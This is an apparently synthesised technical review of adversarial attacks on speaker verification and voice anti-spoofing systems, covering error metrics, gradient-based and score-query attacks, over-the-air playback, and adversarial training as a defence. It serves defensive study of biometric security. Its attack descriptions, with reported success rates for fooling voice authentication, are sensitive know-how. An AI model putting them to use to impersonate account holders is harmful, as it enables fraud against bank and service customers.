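# Adversarial training for speaker verification and voice anti-spoofing

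## Speaker verifiers, spoofing detectors and how their errors are counted

Speaker verification automatically checks a claimed identity by voice. A caller gives a name or an account number and speaks, and a model compares the recording with speech that the account holder supplied earlier. Banks, phone makers and voice-assistant services use it. Voice anti-spoofing distinguishes live human speech from speech that someone has synthesised, converted from another voice or replayed from a recording. Neural networks now do both jobs. A small, deliberate change to the input, often too slight for a listener to notice, can reverse a neural network's output. Adversarial training defends against such changes. The developer alters training recordings so that the model misclassifies them, then trains the model to classify the altered recordings correctly.

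There are therefore two models. Papers call the speaker verifier ASV (automatic speaker verification) or SV, and they usually call the spoofing detector a countermeasure (CM) or presentation attack detection (PAD).

### One login attempt

A customer first enrols by recording a few samples of speech. A network turns them into a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers. Embeddings of one person's speech lie close together, and those of different people's speech lie far apart. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Robust Speaker Verification* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses embeddings of 256 numbers. The system stores the customer's embedding as a reference, $e$.

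Some time later a caller claims to be that customer. The same network computes an embedding $t$ from the new recording, and the verifier scores how similar the two are. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$s = \frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The verifier accepts the claim if $s$ exceeds a threshold that the operator fixed in advance. A higher threshold keeps more impostors out and locks more customers out with them.

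A good voice clone also scores high, because the verifier measures resemblance and is poor at detecting how the sound was produced. A spoofing detector is added to catch such recordings. It analyzes only the new recording, without comparing it to the enrolled voice, and computes a second score, which is higher for speech that seems live and has its own threshold. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, a cascade in which only recordings that pass the detector reach the verifier. The caller gets in if both models accept. Either way, the caller sees a single decision from the whole system.

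Researchers call each attempt a trial and sort trials into three kinds. In a target trial, the claimed speaker is speaking live. In a nontarget trial, another person is speaking live without trying to imitate the claimed speaker. In a spoofed trial, the speech is synthetic, converted or replayed. The cascade should accept only target trials. It can fail in four ways: the detector rejects a target, the verifier rejects a target, both accept a nontarget, or both accept a spoof. If the detector rejects a nontarget by mistake, it does no harm, because the cascade should reject nontargets anyway.

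Most of the labelled trials in this field come from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. The 2015 edition covered synthetic and converted speech made by ten methods, five of which appeared only in the final test, according to *Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic SpeakerVerification System* (2017). The 2017 edition covered replayed recordings. The 2019 edition covered both kinds of attack and added speech from newer neural synthesisers. Its "logical access" task used synthetic or converted speech fed into the system, bypassing the microphone, and its "physical access" task used simulated replay in front of the microphone. The 2021 edition, whose rules Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021) set out in *ASVspoof 2021*, sent the logical-access speech over telephone and internet-call networks, used mostly real replays, and added a deepfake task with no verifier. The fifth edition drew on almost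 2,000 speakers, each with their own recording equipment, whereas earlier editions had about 100 in studio conditions. It was also the first to include adversarial attacks, according to its results paper, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026).

### False acceptance, false rejection and the equal error rate

The false rejection rate, or miss rate, is the share of positive trials, those a model should accept, that it rejects. The false acceptance rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of negative trials that it accepts. Positive trials contain the target speaker's speech for the verifier and live speech from any speaker for the detector. Moving the decision threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

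In a made-up example, ten target trials score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.69, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.38, and ten nontarget trials score 0.61, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.35, 0.30, 0.24, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.53, the verifier rejects two targets and accepts two nontargets, so the EER is 20%. An attacker then alters the ten nontarget recordings so that each scores 0.20 higher.

| Threshold | False rejections (of 10) | False acceptances (of 10) | False acceptances after the attack (of 10) |
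|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.53 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The clean EER (the EER on unaltered audio) is 20%. Under attack it rises to 30%, because the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates now meet at a threshold of 0.65. But a bank that had set its threshold at 0.53 before the attack would let in half of the attackers. The EER under attack applies only if the operator has seen the attack and raised the threshold in response, which also turns away more customers. It can therefore make an attack look milder than it would be against a running system, so readers need to know whether a robustness result gives the EER under attack or the false-acceptance rate at the original threshold.

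The EER also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which few operators would. Delgado and colleagues reported it in 2021 "for legacy only", noting that the international standards for biometric testing had deprecated it. Researchers still use it widely to compare and select models because it is a single number and requires no assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is.

A cascade's error has to be measured on the whole cascade, because it can't be calculated from the separate EERs of its models. Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022) did this in *GANBA* with the 2019 logical-access data. Their verifier had an EER of 4.71% against live impostors and 30.58% once the test included spoofed recordings. Their detector had an EER of 5.85% on its own task. To compute a joint EER for the pair, they gave a score of minus infinity to every recording that either model rejected,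 then calculated a single EER over all three kinds of trial. The joint EER was 19.87%, so adding the detector removed about a third of the verifier's error.

The joint EER also depends on the mix of trials, because it pools live impostors and spoofs into one class to reject. The evaluation list for the 2019 logical-access data has 33,327 live impostor trials and 63,882 spoof trials, and a different ratio would give a different joint EER for the same two models. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) address this in *t-EER*. The cascade has two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds make its false acceptance and false rejection rates equal. They choose the one pair at which the rates of rejected targets, accepted live impostors and accepted spoofs are all equal. That shared rate, the concurrent t-EER, does not change with the mix.

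### The tandem detection cost

The organisers' own answer was to put a price on each error. The first two challenges had scored detectors alone, by EER; *t-DCF* (2018) proposed a tandem detection cost function in its place, and it became the main ASVspoof metric in 2019. The idea is to fix a verifier, place the detector under test in front of it, and add up what the cascade's mistakes would cost on average. In the simplified form that Kinnunen and colleagues derived in 2020, the cost at detector threshold $\tau$ is

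$$\text{t-DCF}(\tau) = C_0 + C_1\,P_{\text{miss}}^{\text{cm}}(\tau) + C_2\,P_{\text{fa}}^{\text{cm}}(\tau),$$

where $P_{\text{miss}}^{\text{cm}}$ and $P_{\text{fa}}^{\text{cm}}$ are the detector's false rejection and false acceptance rates. The three coefficients hold everything about the verifier and the setting:

$$C_0 = p_T\,k_T\,v_T + p_N\,k_N\,v_N$$

$$C_1 = p_T\,k_T - C_0$$

$$C_2 = p_S\,k_S\,v_S$$

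The subscripts $T$, $N$ and $S$ stand for target, nontarget and spoofed trials. For each kind, $p$ is its assumed share of all login attempts, and $k$ is the cost of one wrong decision by the cascade: rejecting a target, accepting a live impostor or accepting a spoof. The verifier's error rate $v$ is the share of targets it rejects, or the share of live impostors or of spoofs it accepts. $C_0$ is the cost of the verifier's errors if the detector were perfect. The formula for $C_1$ subtracts $C_0$ because the verifier cannot make an error on a recording that the detector has already rejected.

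The raw cost is hard to interpret, so the organisers divide it by $C_0 + \min\{C_1, C_2\}$, the cost with a dummy detector that accepts everything or rejects everything, whichever gives the lower cost. A normalised cost of 1 means the detector is no better than the dummy. The min t-DCF is the minimum normalised cost over all thresholds.

In 2021 the assumed shares were 94.05% targets, 0.95% live impostors and 5% spoofs, with a cost of 1 for rejecting a target and 10 for accepting either a live impostor or a spoof. For a verifier that rejects 5% of targets and accepts 5% of live impostors and half of all spoofs, $C_0 \approx 0.052$, $C_1 \approx 0.889$ and $C_2 = 0.25$. A detector threshold that rejects 4% of live speech and accepts 6% of spoofs then gives a normalised cost of 0.34. If the two rates are swapped, the cost rises to 0.38. Accepting a spoof costs ten times as much as rejecting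 a target, but targets are so much more common that the detector's false rejection rate has about three and a half times the weight of its false acceptance rate. If adversarial training makes a detector reject more live speech, the extra rejections carry this higher weight.

Min t-DCF values from the 2019 and 2021 editions are not comparable, because the 2019 formula left out $C_0$ and the 2021 formula included it. The minimum also relies on a threshold chosen using the correct answers, so it can be much lower than the cost obtained in practice. For one of the two best logical-access entries of 2019, Kinnunen and colleagues found a normalised cost of 0.037 with the detector threshold tuned on the test data, and 0.326 with the threshold tuned beforehand on development data. In the replay task, where a single simulation procedure had produced all the attacks, the best entry's cost barely changed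 (0.0715 against 0.0718). The logical-access scores had shifted because the test data contained spoofs unlike those in the development data, and adversarial attacks are designed to cause such shifts.

The formula also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so it multiplies the detector's error rate on spoofs by the verifier's. The organisers defend this on practical grounds, because different teams often build the two models, using different features and different speakers, and each team can then measure its error rates separately. The assumption is a poor fit for a joint attack, in which the attacker shapes one recording to pass both models, because the two errors then have a common cause.

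For the fifth edition, the organisers replaced both main metrics. They now rank detectors by minDCF, a simpler cost equal to $1.90\,P_{\text{miss}} + P_{\text{fa}}$ at the threshold that minimises it, and whole systems by an "architecture-agnostic" cost (a-DCF). *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), an earlier overview of the challenge, defines the a-DCF as a weighted sum of the rates for rejected targets, accepted live impostors and accepted spoofs. The a-DCF needs only one final score per trial, so it also works for systems without a separate detector.

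### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. If $X$ is a recording (or the spectral features computed from it) with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that the model $f$ gives $f(X) = y$ but $f(X + \delta) = \tilde{y}$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. To keep the change small, experimenters usually impose a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and require

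$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon,$$

meaning that no single value in the input may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The baseline detectors of the fifth challenge take four seconds of waveform, or 64,000 values, and the attacker could shift every one of them by up to that amount. The detectors in *GANBA* take a log-power spectrum of 256 frequency bins by 600 time frames. A budget of 1.0 there has no fixed equivalent in a waveform, so budgets from different papers can be compared only if both apply to the same kind of input on the same scale.

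Adversarial recordings do not all fit neatly into the three kinds of trial. If an attacker perturbs a spoofed recording until the detector classifies it as live speech, the result is still a spoof. But an attacker may instead perturb another person's live speech until the verifier accepts it as the target's. The 2021 rules define bona fide speech as a recording of a live human "without any modification", which excludes the perturbed recording, but it has not been synthesised, converted or replayed either. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues avoided the problem by perturbing only spoofed recordings.

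Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how each input value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. In *GANBA*, the black-box attacker may query the system repeatedly, sees each acceptance or rejection, and trains a substitute model on these decisions. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) similarly reserves "black-box" for attackers who see at most a yes or no, and uses "grey-box" for those who can read the scores. Other black-box attackers make no queries and rely on a perturbation built against one model also working on another. A defence that works against these attackers may still fail against attackers with more access.

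### Three meanings of "adversarial training"

*The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences against adversarial examples into three families: changing the model, cleaning the input, and detecting and discarding altered inputs. Adversarial training belongs to the first family. During training, the developer perturbs recordings to raise the model's loss, then updates the model on them with their correct labels. Formally, the model's parameters minimise a loss that the perturbation maximises. Speech researchers also use this phrase, or a very similar one, for two other techniques.

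One is the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces artificial data, a discriminator network learns to tell them from real data, and the two improve in alternation. The developer usually wants the generator, for instance to synthesise speech, and is not concerned with security. *GANBA* is a borderline case because it is built as a GAN but has the purpose of adversarial training. Its generator modifies spoofed speech so that the detector accepts it, without changing the speaker embedding. The detector serves as the discriminator and learns to reject the modified speech. Unlike in adversarial training, no fixed budget $\varepsilon$ limits the generator.

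The other is domain-adversarial training, which aims to produce an embedding unaffected by noise or the recording channel. Zhou and colleagues added noise, music or background speech to their training recordings and trained a second classifier to identify from the embedding what they had added. Between the two networks they placed a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the training signal passed back to the embedding network, so that network learns to make the added sound harder to identify. The total loss was the speaker loss plus 0.01 times the classifier's loss. On the harder of their two VoxCeleb test lists, pooled over clean and noisy conditions, the EER fell from 2.792% with ordinary noise augmentation to 2.739%. The "adversary" here is a classifier used during training, and the added sounds came from a public library of noise recordings. They weren't chosen to make the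 verifier fail, so the gain isn't evidence that the verifier can resist an attacker who chooses sounds for that purpose.

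## How small perturbations are crafted to fool one model

Attacking a network takes the same computation as training it. In training, the developer holds the recordings fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording to raise the loss. For a recording $X$ with correct label $y$, the attacker's problem is

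$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f(X+\delta),\, y\big).$$

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input, which measures how a small change in each input value affects $L$.

The loss function depends on the model. *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Adi and colleagues, 2018) attacks a verifier that scales and shifts the cosine score $s$ to get a probability $p$ that the claimed speaker is talking. For an impostor's recording, the correct label is "different speaker" and the loss is $-\log(1-p)$. The loss rises from about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 to 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99, so the attacker raises it by moving the recording's embedding towards the enrolled one. Other attacks raise the cosine score directly.

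For the detector, the loss on a spoofed recording has the same form, but $p$ is now the probability that the speech is bona fide. The formula doesn't include an enrolled voice, so the attacker needs to know nothing about the customer. To attack the verifier, the attacker normally needs the customer's embedding or some speech from which to compute a similar one. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, removed that need by altering recordings to maximise their average similarity to a large group of speakers. They tested the altered recordings on speakers outside that group, at a threshold set for a 1% false acceptance rate. On average, a recording matched 69% of the women and 38% of the men, up from 2.4% and 0.4% before alteration.

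### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner margin

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(f(X), y)\big).$$

Close to $X$, the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation changes it by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for input value $i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With 64,000 waveform samples, an average $|g_i|$ of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the small increases from each sample add up to 1.28, although no sample moves by more than 0.2% of full scale.

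The linear estimate gets worse further from $X$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$X_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(X_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{X_k} L(f(X_k), y))\big).$$

The clip operation moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) chose the step size $\alpha$ so that the steps added up to the budget, for example ten steps of 0.1 for $\varepsilon = 1$. They ran the search from five random starting points within the budget and kept the result with the highest loss, because a single run can get stuck. This takes 50 gradient computations, compared with one for FGSM. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which attacks detectors of synthetic singing,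 uses 30 steps of 0.004 with a budget of 0.01. Its steps could add up to twelve times the budget, which gives the search room to change direction.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem round in 2017. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the highest loss within it, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g(X+\delta).$$

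The constant $c$ sets how much a successful attack counts against a small change. The function $g$ is a margin. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, adapted it to a verifier with score $S$ and acceptance threshold $\theta$:

$$g(X) = \max\{\theta - S(X),\, -\kappa\}.$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the function stops falling once the score reaches the threshold, so the attacker has no reason to distort the recording further. A larger $\kappa$ requires the score to pass the threshold by that amount. For a detector, the corresponding margin is the network's raw output for "spoofed" minus its raw output for "bona fide". The margin also avoids the problem of the log-probability loss's gradient nearly vanishing when the model assigns the correct answer a probability close to 1.

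Chen and colleagues kept the budget $\varepsilon$ fixed and minimised only the margin. Requiring extra confidence, set by $\kappa$, made their recordings more likely to work on a second verifier. In one test between two verifiers of the same type, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the success rate reached 100% at $\kappa = 4.5$.

### Waveforms, spectral features and loudness

Many networks take spectral features as input. A program computes these by cutting the waveform into short overlapping frames, measuring the energy at each frequency and usually taking the logarithm. An attacker can carry the gradient back through these calculations and perturb the waveform itself, which produces an ordinary sound file. Perturbing the features instead produces a grid of numbers that may not correspond to any sound, because neighbouring frames share samples and their energies cannot vary independently. The grid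 also lacks the phase of the sound wave. To play or submit the result, the attacker has to construct a waveform whose features are close to the grid, which loses part of the perturbation.

Marras and colleagues measured this loss on the VGGVox verifier. Perturbed spectrograms fed straight into the network matched 67.9% of women and 23.2% of men. After the researchers converted them to audio with Griffin-Lim, a standard algorithm for estimating a waveform from a spectrogram, the rates fell to 28.1% and 5.7%. Perturbing the waveform directly, which requires no conversion, gave 67.0% and 21.2%. A success rate for perturbed features can therefore greatly overstate the threat if researchers never converted the features back to audio.

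On a waveform, the budget also puts a limit on loudness. Suppose the samples run from −1 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.002$. The power of a signal is the mean of its squared samples, so the noise power is at most $0.002^2 = 0.000004$. If the speech has power 0.004, the signal-to-noise ratio is at least

$$10 \log_{10} \frac{0.004}{0.000004} = 30 \text{ dB}.$$

Chen and colleagues used this budget and measured average signal-to-noise ratios of about 31 dB. For the same speech, a budget of 0.01 guarantees at least 16 dB, and a budget of 0.05 only 2 dB. The benchmark *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) runs FGSM with budgets from 0.001 to 0.2. With the same speech as above, FGSM noise at a budget of 0.2 would have ten times the power of the speech.

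On a log spectrum, if the logarithm is natural, adding 5 to one value multiplies the power at that frequency and moment by 148.

### Two early experiments

Kreuk and colleagues knew of no earlier work on adversarial examples against speaker verifiers. They trained a recurrent network on two sets of telephone-quality speech, YOHO and NTIMIT, each with two kinds of features: the mel spectrum, which spaces frequency bands roughly as human hearing does, and MFCCs, a compressed form of it. They applied FGSM to the features of the test recordings, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.2 and 0.3.

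| Data and features | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, perturbed | False acceptances, original | False acceptances, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 85.50% | 37.50% | 1.46% | 69.76% |
| YOHO, MFCC | 87.50% | 25.75% | 4.88% | 94.63% |
| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 84.26% | 24.40% | 10.98% | 79.19% |
| NTIMIT, MFCC | 82.14% | 10.20% | 1.73% | 82.08% |

These are white-box results, and the perturbed features went directly into the network without being converted to audio. The transfer tests were closer to a real attack. Kreuk and colleagues used the NTIMIT mel-spectrum model to perturb recordings, reconstructed the audio and gave it to the YOHO model that used MFCCs. The false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 46%. When both models were trained on YOHO and only the features differed, it rose from 16% to 46%. Eight listeners tried to match altered and unaltered reconstructions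 to a reference and were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers acknowledged that the verifiers were weak even before the attack and blamed the small training sets. Even so, a perturbation made without access to the target model got nearly half of the impostors accepted.

Liu and colleagues did the equivalent for spoofing detectors a year later, using the ASVspoof 2019 logical-access data. They rebuilt two designs that had done well in the challenge, a light convolutional network (LCNN) and a residual network called SENet12. The large LCNN had 10 million parameters, while the small LCNN and SENet12 each had about half a million. They perturbed log-power spectra and reconstructed the waveforms using the original phase. The table gives equal error rates in percent.

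| Detector | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, large | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 93.1 |
| LCNN, small | 6.2 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 73.6 | 48.4 | 89.8 |
| SENet12 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 24.9 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 87.2 |

An EER above 50% means the detector tends to score spoofs higher than live speech, so reversing its decisions would improve them. FGSM levels off near 50% because its single long step overshoots the region where the gradient was accurate. PGD recomputes the gradient after each smaller step and raises the EER much further with the same budget. Five listeners compared 50 pairs at the largest budget and picked the matching recording 48.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

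The increase may overstate how much the attack helps impostors. Liu and colleagues describe perturbing the evaluation set, without saying that they altered only the spoofs. If they also perturbed live speech, part of the increase comes from live recordings pushed towards "spoofed", which doesn't help an impostor. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (Das, Tian and colleagues, 2020) understates the effect by representing this experiment with a rise from 3.87% to 4.69%, the mildest result in the table.

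The perturbations also transferred between all three detectors. Those made on the large LCNN did the most damage to other models, and they worked better on the small LCNN than on SENet12, which has a different architecture. Perturbations made on the two small models did less damage to the large one. An attacker therefore does not need the target's parameters, and the attack works better when the perturbations are made on a large substitute that resembles the target.

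### Attackers who see only scores

Das and colleagues questioned how realistic white-box attacks are, since someone with full access to a system may have no need to forge speech. Some systems do return a similarity score with each decision, and scores are enough to estimate a gradient. (Kamel and colleagues would call this a grey-box attack; the experimenters call it black-box.)

The attack in *Who is Real Bob?*, named FakeBob, adds random noise $u_j$ to the current recording, submits $m$ noisy copies and computes the margin $g$ from each returned score. The estimated gradient is

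$$\frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(X+\sigma u_j)\,u_j,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Noise that raises the margin gets a large weight, and the average points in the direction of increase. The attack then steps the opposite way and clips, as in PGD. With 50 copies per step and $\varepsilon = 0.002$, it succeeded in 99% of attempts against two older types of verifier, after an average of 84 steps for one and 39 for the other, or about 4,200 and 1,950 queries. Chen and colleagues had set the thresholds so that these verifiers accepted about 10% of ordinary impostors, which made the attacker's job easier.

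Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, argue against searching over raw waveforms, because three seconds of audio contain 48,000 samples and most changes to them have little to do with who is speaking. They retrained a text-to-speech model to generate speech that matches a given speaker embedding. The attacker then searches over embeddings, and the retrained model produces the audio. This audio is synthetic speech with no perturbation budget, so the attack is of a different kind from FakeBob, though both exploit the same leaked scores.

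Hwang and colleagues tested five recent open-source verifiers on 100 target recordings. At the EER threshold, a search over unrestricted waveforms needed 6,300 queries on average and the new method about 300. At a stricter threshold, the averages were 13,600 and 800. Both methods had 100% success at both thresholds. An unmodified text-to-speech model, searched in the same way, succeeded in only 72.6% of attempts at the stricter threshold. The new method's success depended on its training objective. When the researchers trained the model only to reproduce each speaker's embedding, success against one verifier fell to 6%. It returned to 100% when they also trained the model to preserve the similarities between speakers.

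A second version of the attack uses 50 queries and no search. Each score is approximately the inner product of a known embedding and the unknown enrolled one, so 50 scores give 50 linear equations from which the attacker can estimate the enrolled embedding. Speech generated from the estimate passed the five verifiers in 62% to 92% of attempts at the EER threshold, and in 17% to 60% at the stricter one. Neither version requires a recording of the victim.

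Both versions depend on access to the system's scores. Hwang and colleagues asked for permission to test commercial services but did not get it. They also left out liveness checks and tried only one deepfake detector, in what they call a lightweight probe. The detector flagged their speech less often than ordinary synthetic speech, but these experiments give little evidence of how often the attack would pass a full cascade.

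### Playing the altered audio through a loudspeaker

An attacker who cannot submit a file has to play it to a microphone. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound, so a perturbation tuned to exact sample values may not survive. For such tests, Chen and colleagues raised their perturbation budget to 0.05, 25 times the earlier one. Against a system that recognised five enrolled speakers and could reject everyone else, their attacks succeeded in every attempt at up to one metre, in 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. The louder perturbations were also easy to hear. In a listening test, 84.8% of responses reported noise in altered recordings that had been made with a budget of 0.1 and had survived playback, compared with 10.7% for unaltered recordings. Listeners still attributed altered recordings to the original speaker about as often as they did unaltered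 ones.

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvSV 2.0, the largest set of such recordings, with about 630,000 altered recordings totalling 800 hours. The researchers ran PGD on the verifier's cosine score with up to 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, then played the results through three loudspeakers and recorded them on three phones. They attacked four verifiers with clean EERs of about 1% to 2%. Each cell below gives the success rate in percent for the digital file, followed by the average rate after playback.

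| Perturbation made on | Tested on RawNet | Tested on ECAPA | Tested on ResNet | Tested on XVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 100 → 33.5 | 14.3 → 10.8 | 11.2 → 9.0 | 23.0 → 16.8 |
| ECAPA | 72.0 → 59.4 | 100 → 100 | 49.1 → 45.1 | 78.2 → 65.7 |
| ResNet | 36.9 → 28.9 | 41.8 → 34.3 | 100 → 100 | 62.4 → 50.0 |
| XVector | 51.1 → 43.3 | 56.7 → 47.5 | 45.1 → 41.9 | 100 → 100 |

White-box attacks on three of the verifiers were no less successful after playback through a loudspeaker, but the attack on RawNet succeeded only about a third as often. RawNet learns features from the raw waveform, while the other three use MFCCs, which Wang and colleagues think are less sensitive to the distortions of playback. After playback, perturbations made on ECAPA fooled RawNet more often (59.4%) than those made on RawNet itself (33.5%). Full knowledge of the target model helps an attacker less if the attack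 relies on details that a loudspeaker cannot reproduce.

Attackers can plan for the distortion that playback adds. Wang and colleagues trained a network to simulate playback and used its output both to start the search and to check whether an altered recording would still work. This doubled the white-box success rate on RawNet after real playback, to 66.9%. They also made perturbations that fooled three verifiers at once and tried them on the fourth. With ECAPA as the fourth, these succeeded in 57.8% of attempts after real playback and 75.8% after simulated playback.

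The recordings were made in a soundproof studio, with the phone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker at a fixed angle, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary room. Chen and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell from 100% in a quiet room to 57% with white noise at 60 dB and 20% at 65 dB, although at 65 dB the system also rejected 40% of ordinary recordings from enrolled speakers.

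These success rates count only the verifier's decision, and a recording played through a loudspeaker is a replay, which many spoofing detectors are designed to catch. To avoid this detection, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*, designed an attack in which the attacker speaks live, reading whatever text the system asks for, while a loudspeaker plays only the perturbation. They optimised the perturbation to work whatever the words, as the adversarial filters of the fifth ASVspoof challenge also do. They also accounted for an estimate of the room's echoes. The verifier then mistakes the attacker for the target speaker.

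## Adversarial training of the speaker model

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss low on recordings as they are:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(X),\,y)\big].$$

Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low on the worst version of each recording within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

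Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training this min-max form for image classifiers in 2018. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Computing the exact inner maximum is infeasible for a network of useful size, so the developer runs an attack such as FGSM or PGD and trains on the resulting examples. If the attack finds only weak perturbations, the network learns to resist only those.

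### One training step

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained a network to identify the speaker of a recording. Each step of their PGD-10 training works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of recordings, each labelled with its speaker.
2. Attack the network in its current state. Ten PGD steps, each of size $\varepsilon/5$, alter the recordings so that the loss for the correct speaker rises.
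3. Compute the loss on clean and on altered recordings, using the correct labels for both, and mix the two.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the mixed loss.

The mixed loss is

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,L(f_\theta(X),y) + w\,L(f_\theta(X+\delta),y).$$

Jati and colleagues set $w = 0.5$ and put equal numbers of clean and altered recordings in each batch. The clean recordings are meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary speech. Setting $w = 1$ gives the pure min-max objective. The developer cannot prepare the altered recordings in advance, because every update changes the network, and a perturbation that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones.

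Generating the attacks takes most of the computing time. An ordinary training example takes one round, meaning one forward and one backward pass through the network. An altered example takes ten rounds to build and one more to train on. If half of the examples are altered, the average is six rounds per example, compared with one and a half for FGSM training. Jati and colleagues wrote that more than ten inner steps would have required too much computation, even though their main network had only 219,000 parameters.

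### One inner step or ten

Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of speech from 251 speakers in LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks. They trained on 90% of each speaker's recordings and tested on the rest. The network computes a mel spectrum and passes it through eight convolutional layers. Gradients flow back through both steps, so the attacks perturbed the waveform itself. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, FGSM and PGD gave a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB. The table gives the percentage of test recordings that the network assigned to the right speaker, averaged over ten runs.

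| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Lipschitz regularisation | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 82 | 96 | 92 |
| FGSM | 25 | 20 | 44 | 73 |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change | 2 | 9 | 10 | 58 |
| PGD-100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Carlini-Wagner, total change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

PGD-10 training raised accuracy under PGD-100, an attack with ten times as many steps, from 0% to 43%. Accuracy fell from about 48% after ten attack steps to 45% after twenty and 43% after a hundred. Jati and colleagues suggest that the perturbation already reaches its maximum allowed size after 20 to 30 steps, so further steps add little.

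Training with FGSM left accuracy under PGD-100 at 0%, and accuracy under FGSM was slightly lower than the undefended network's. Two later studies, described below, got better results from one-step training, so this failure may be partly due to the particular set-up. When Jati and colleagues instead trained the network with added white noise scaled by $\varepsilon$, accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17% and accuracy under PGD-100 stayed at 0%.

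The attack in the last row of the table measures perturbations by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This norm limits the perturbation's total energy but lets individual samples change by more than 0.002. Accuracy under this attack reached only 9%, which Jati and colleagues attribute to training on perturbations limited by their largest value.

However, low accuracy is weaker evidence against the defence here than in the other rows, because this attack has no fixed budget and a more robust model should force it to use a louder perturbation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, measured this on another network for 251 speakers. The $\ell_2$ attack brought accuracy to 0% with or without PGD-10 training, but training lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio of the successful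 recordings from 55.9 dB to 37.0 dB. The attacker therefore needed almost eighty times as much noise power, although noise at 37 dB is still faint.

### Penalising sharp changes

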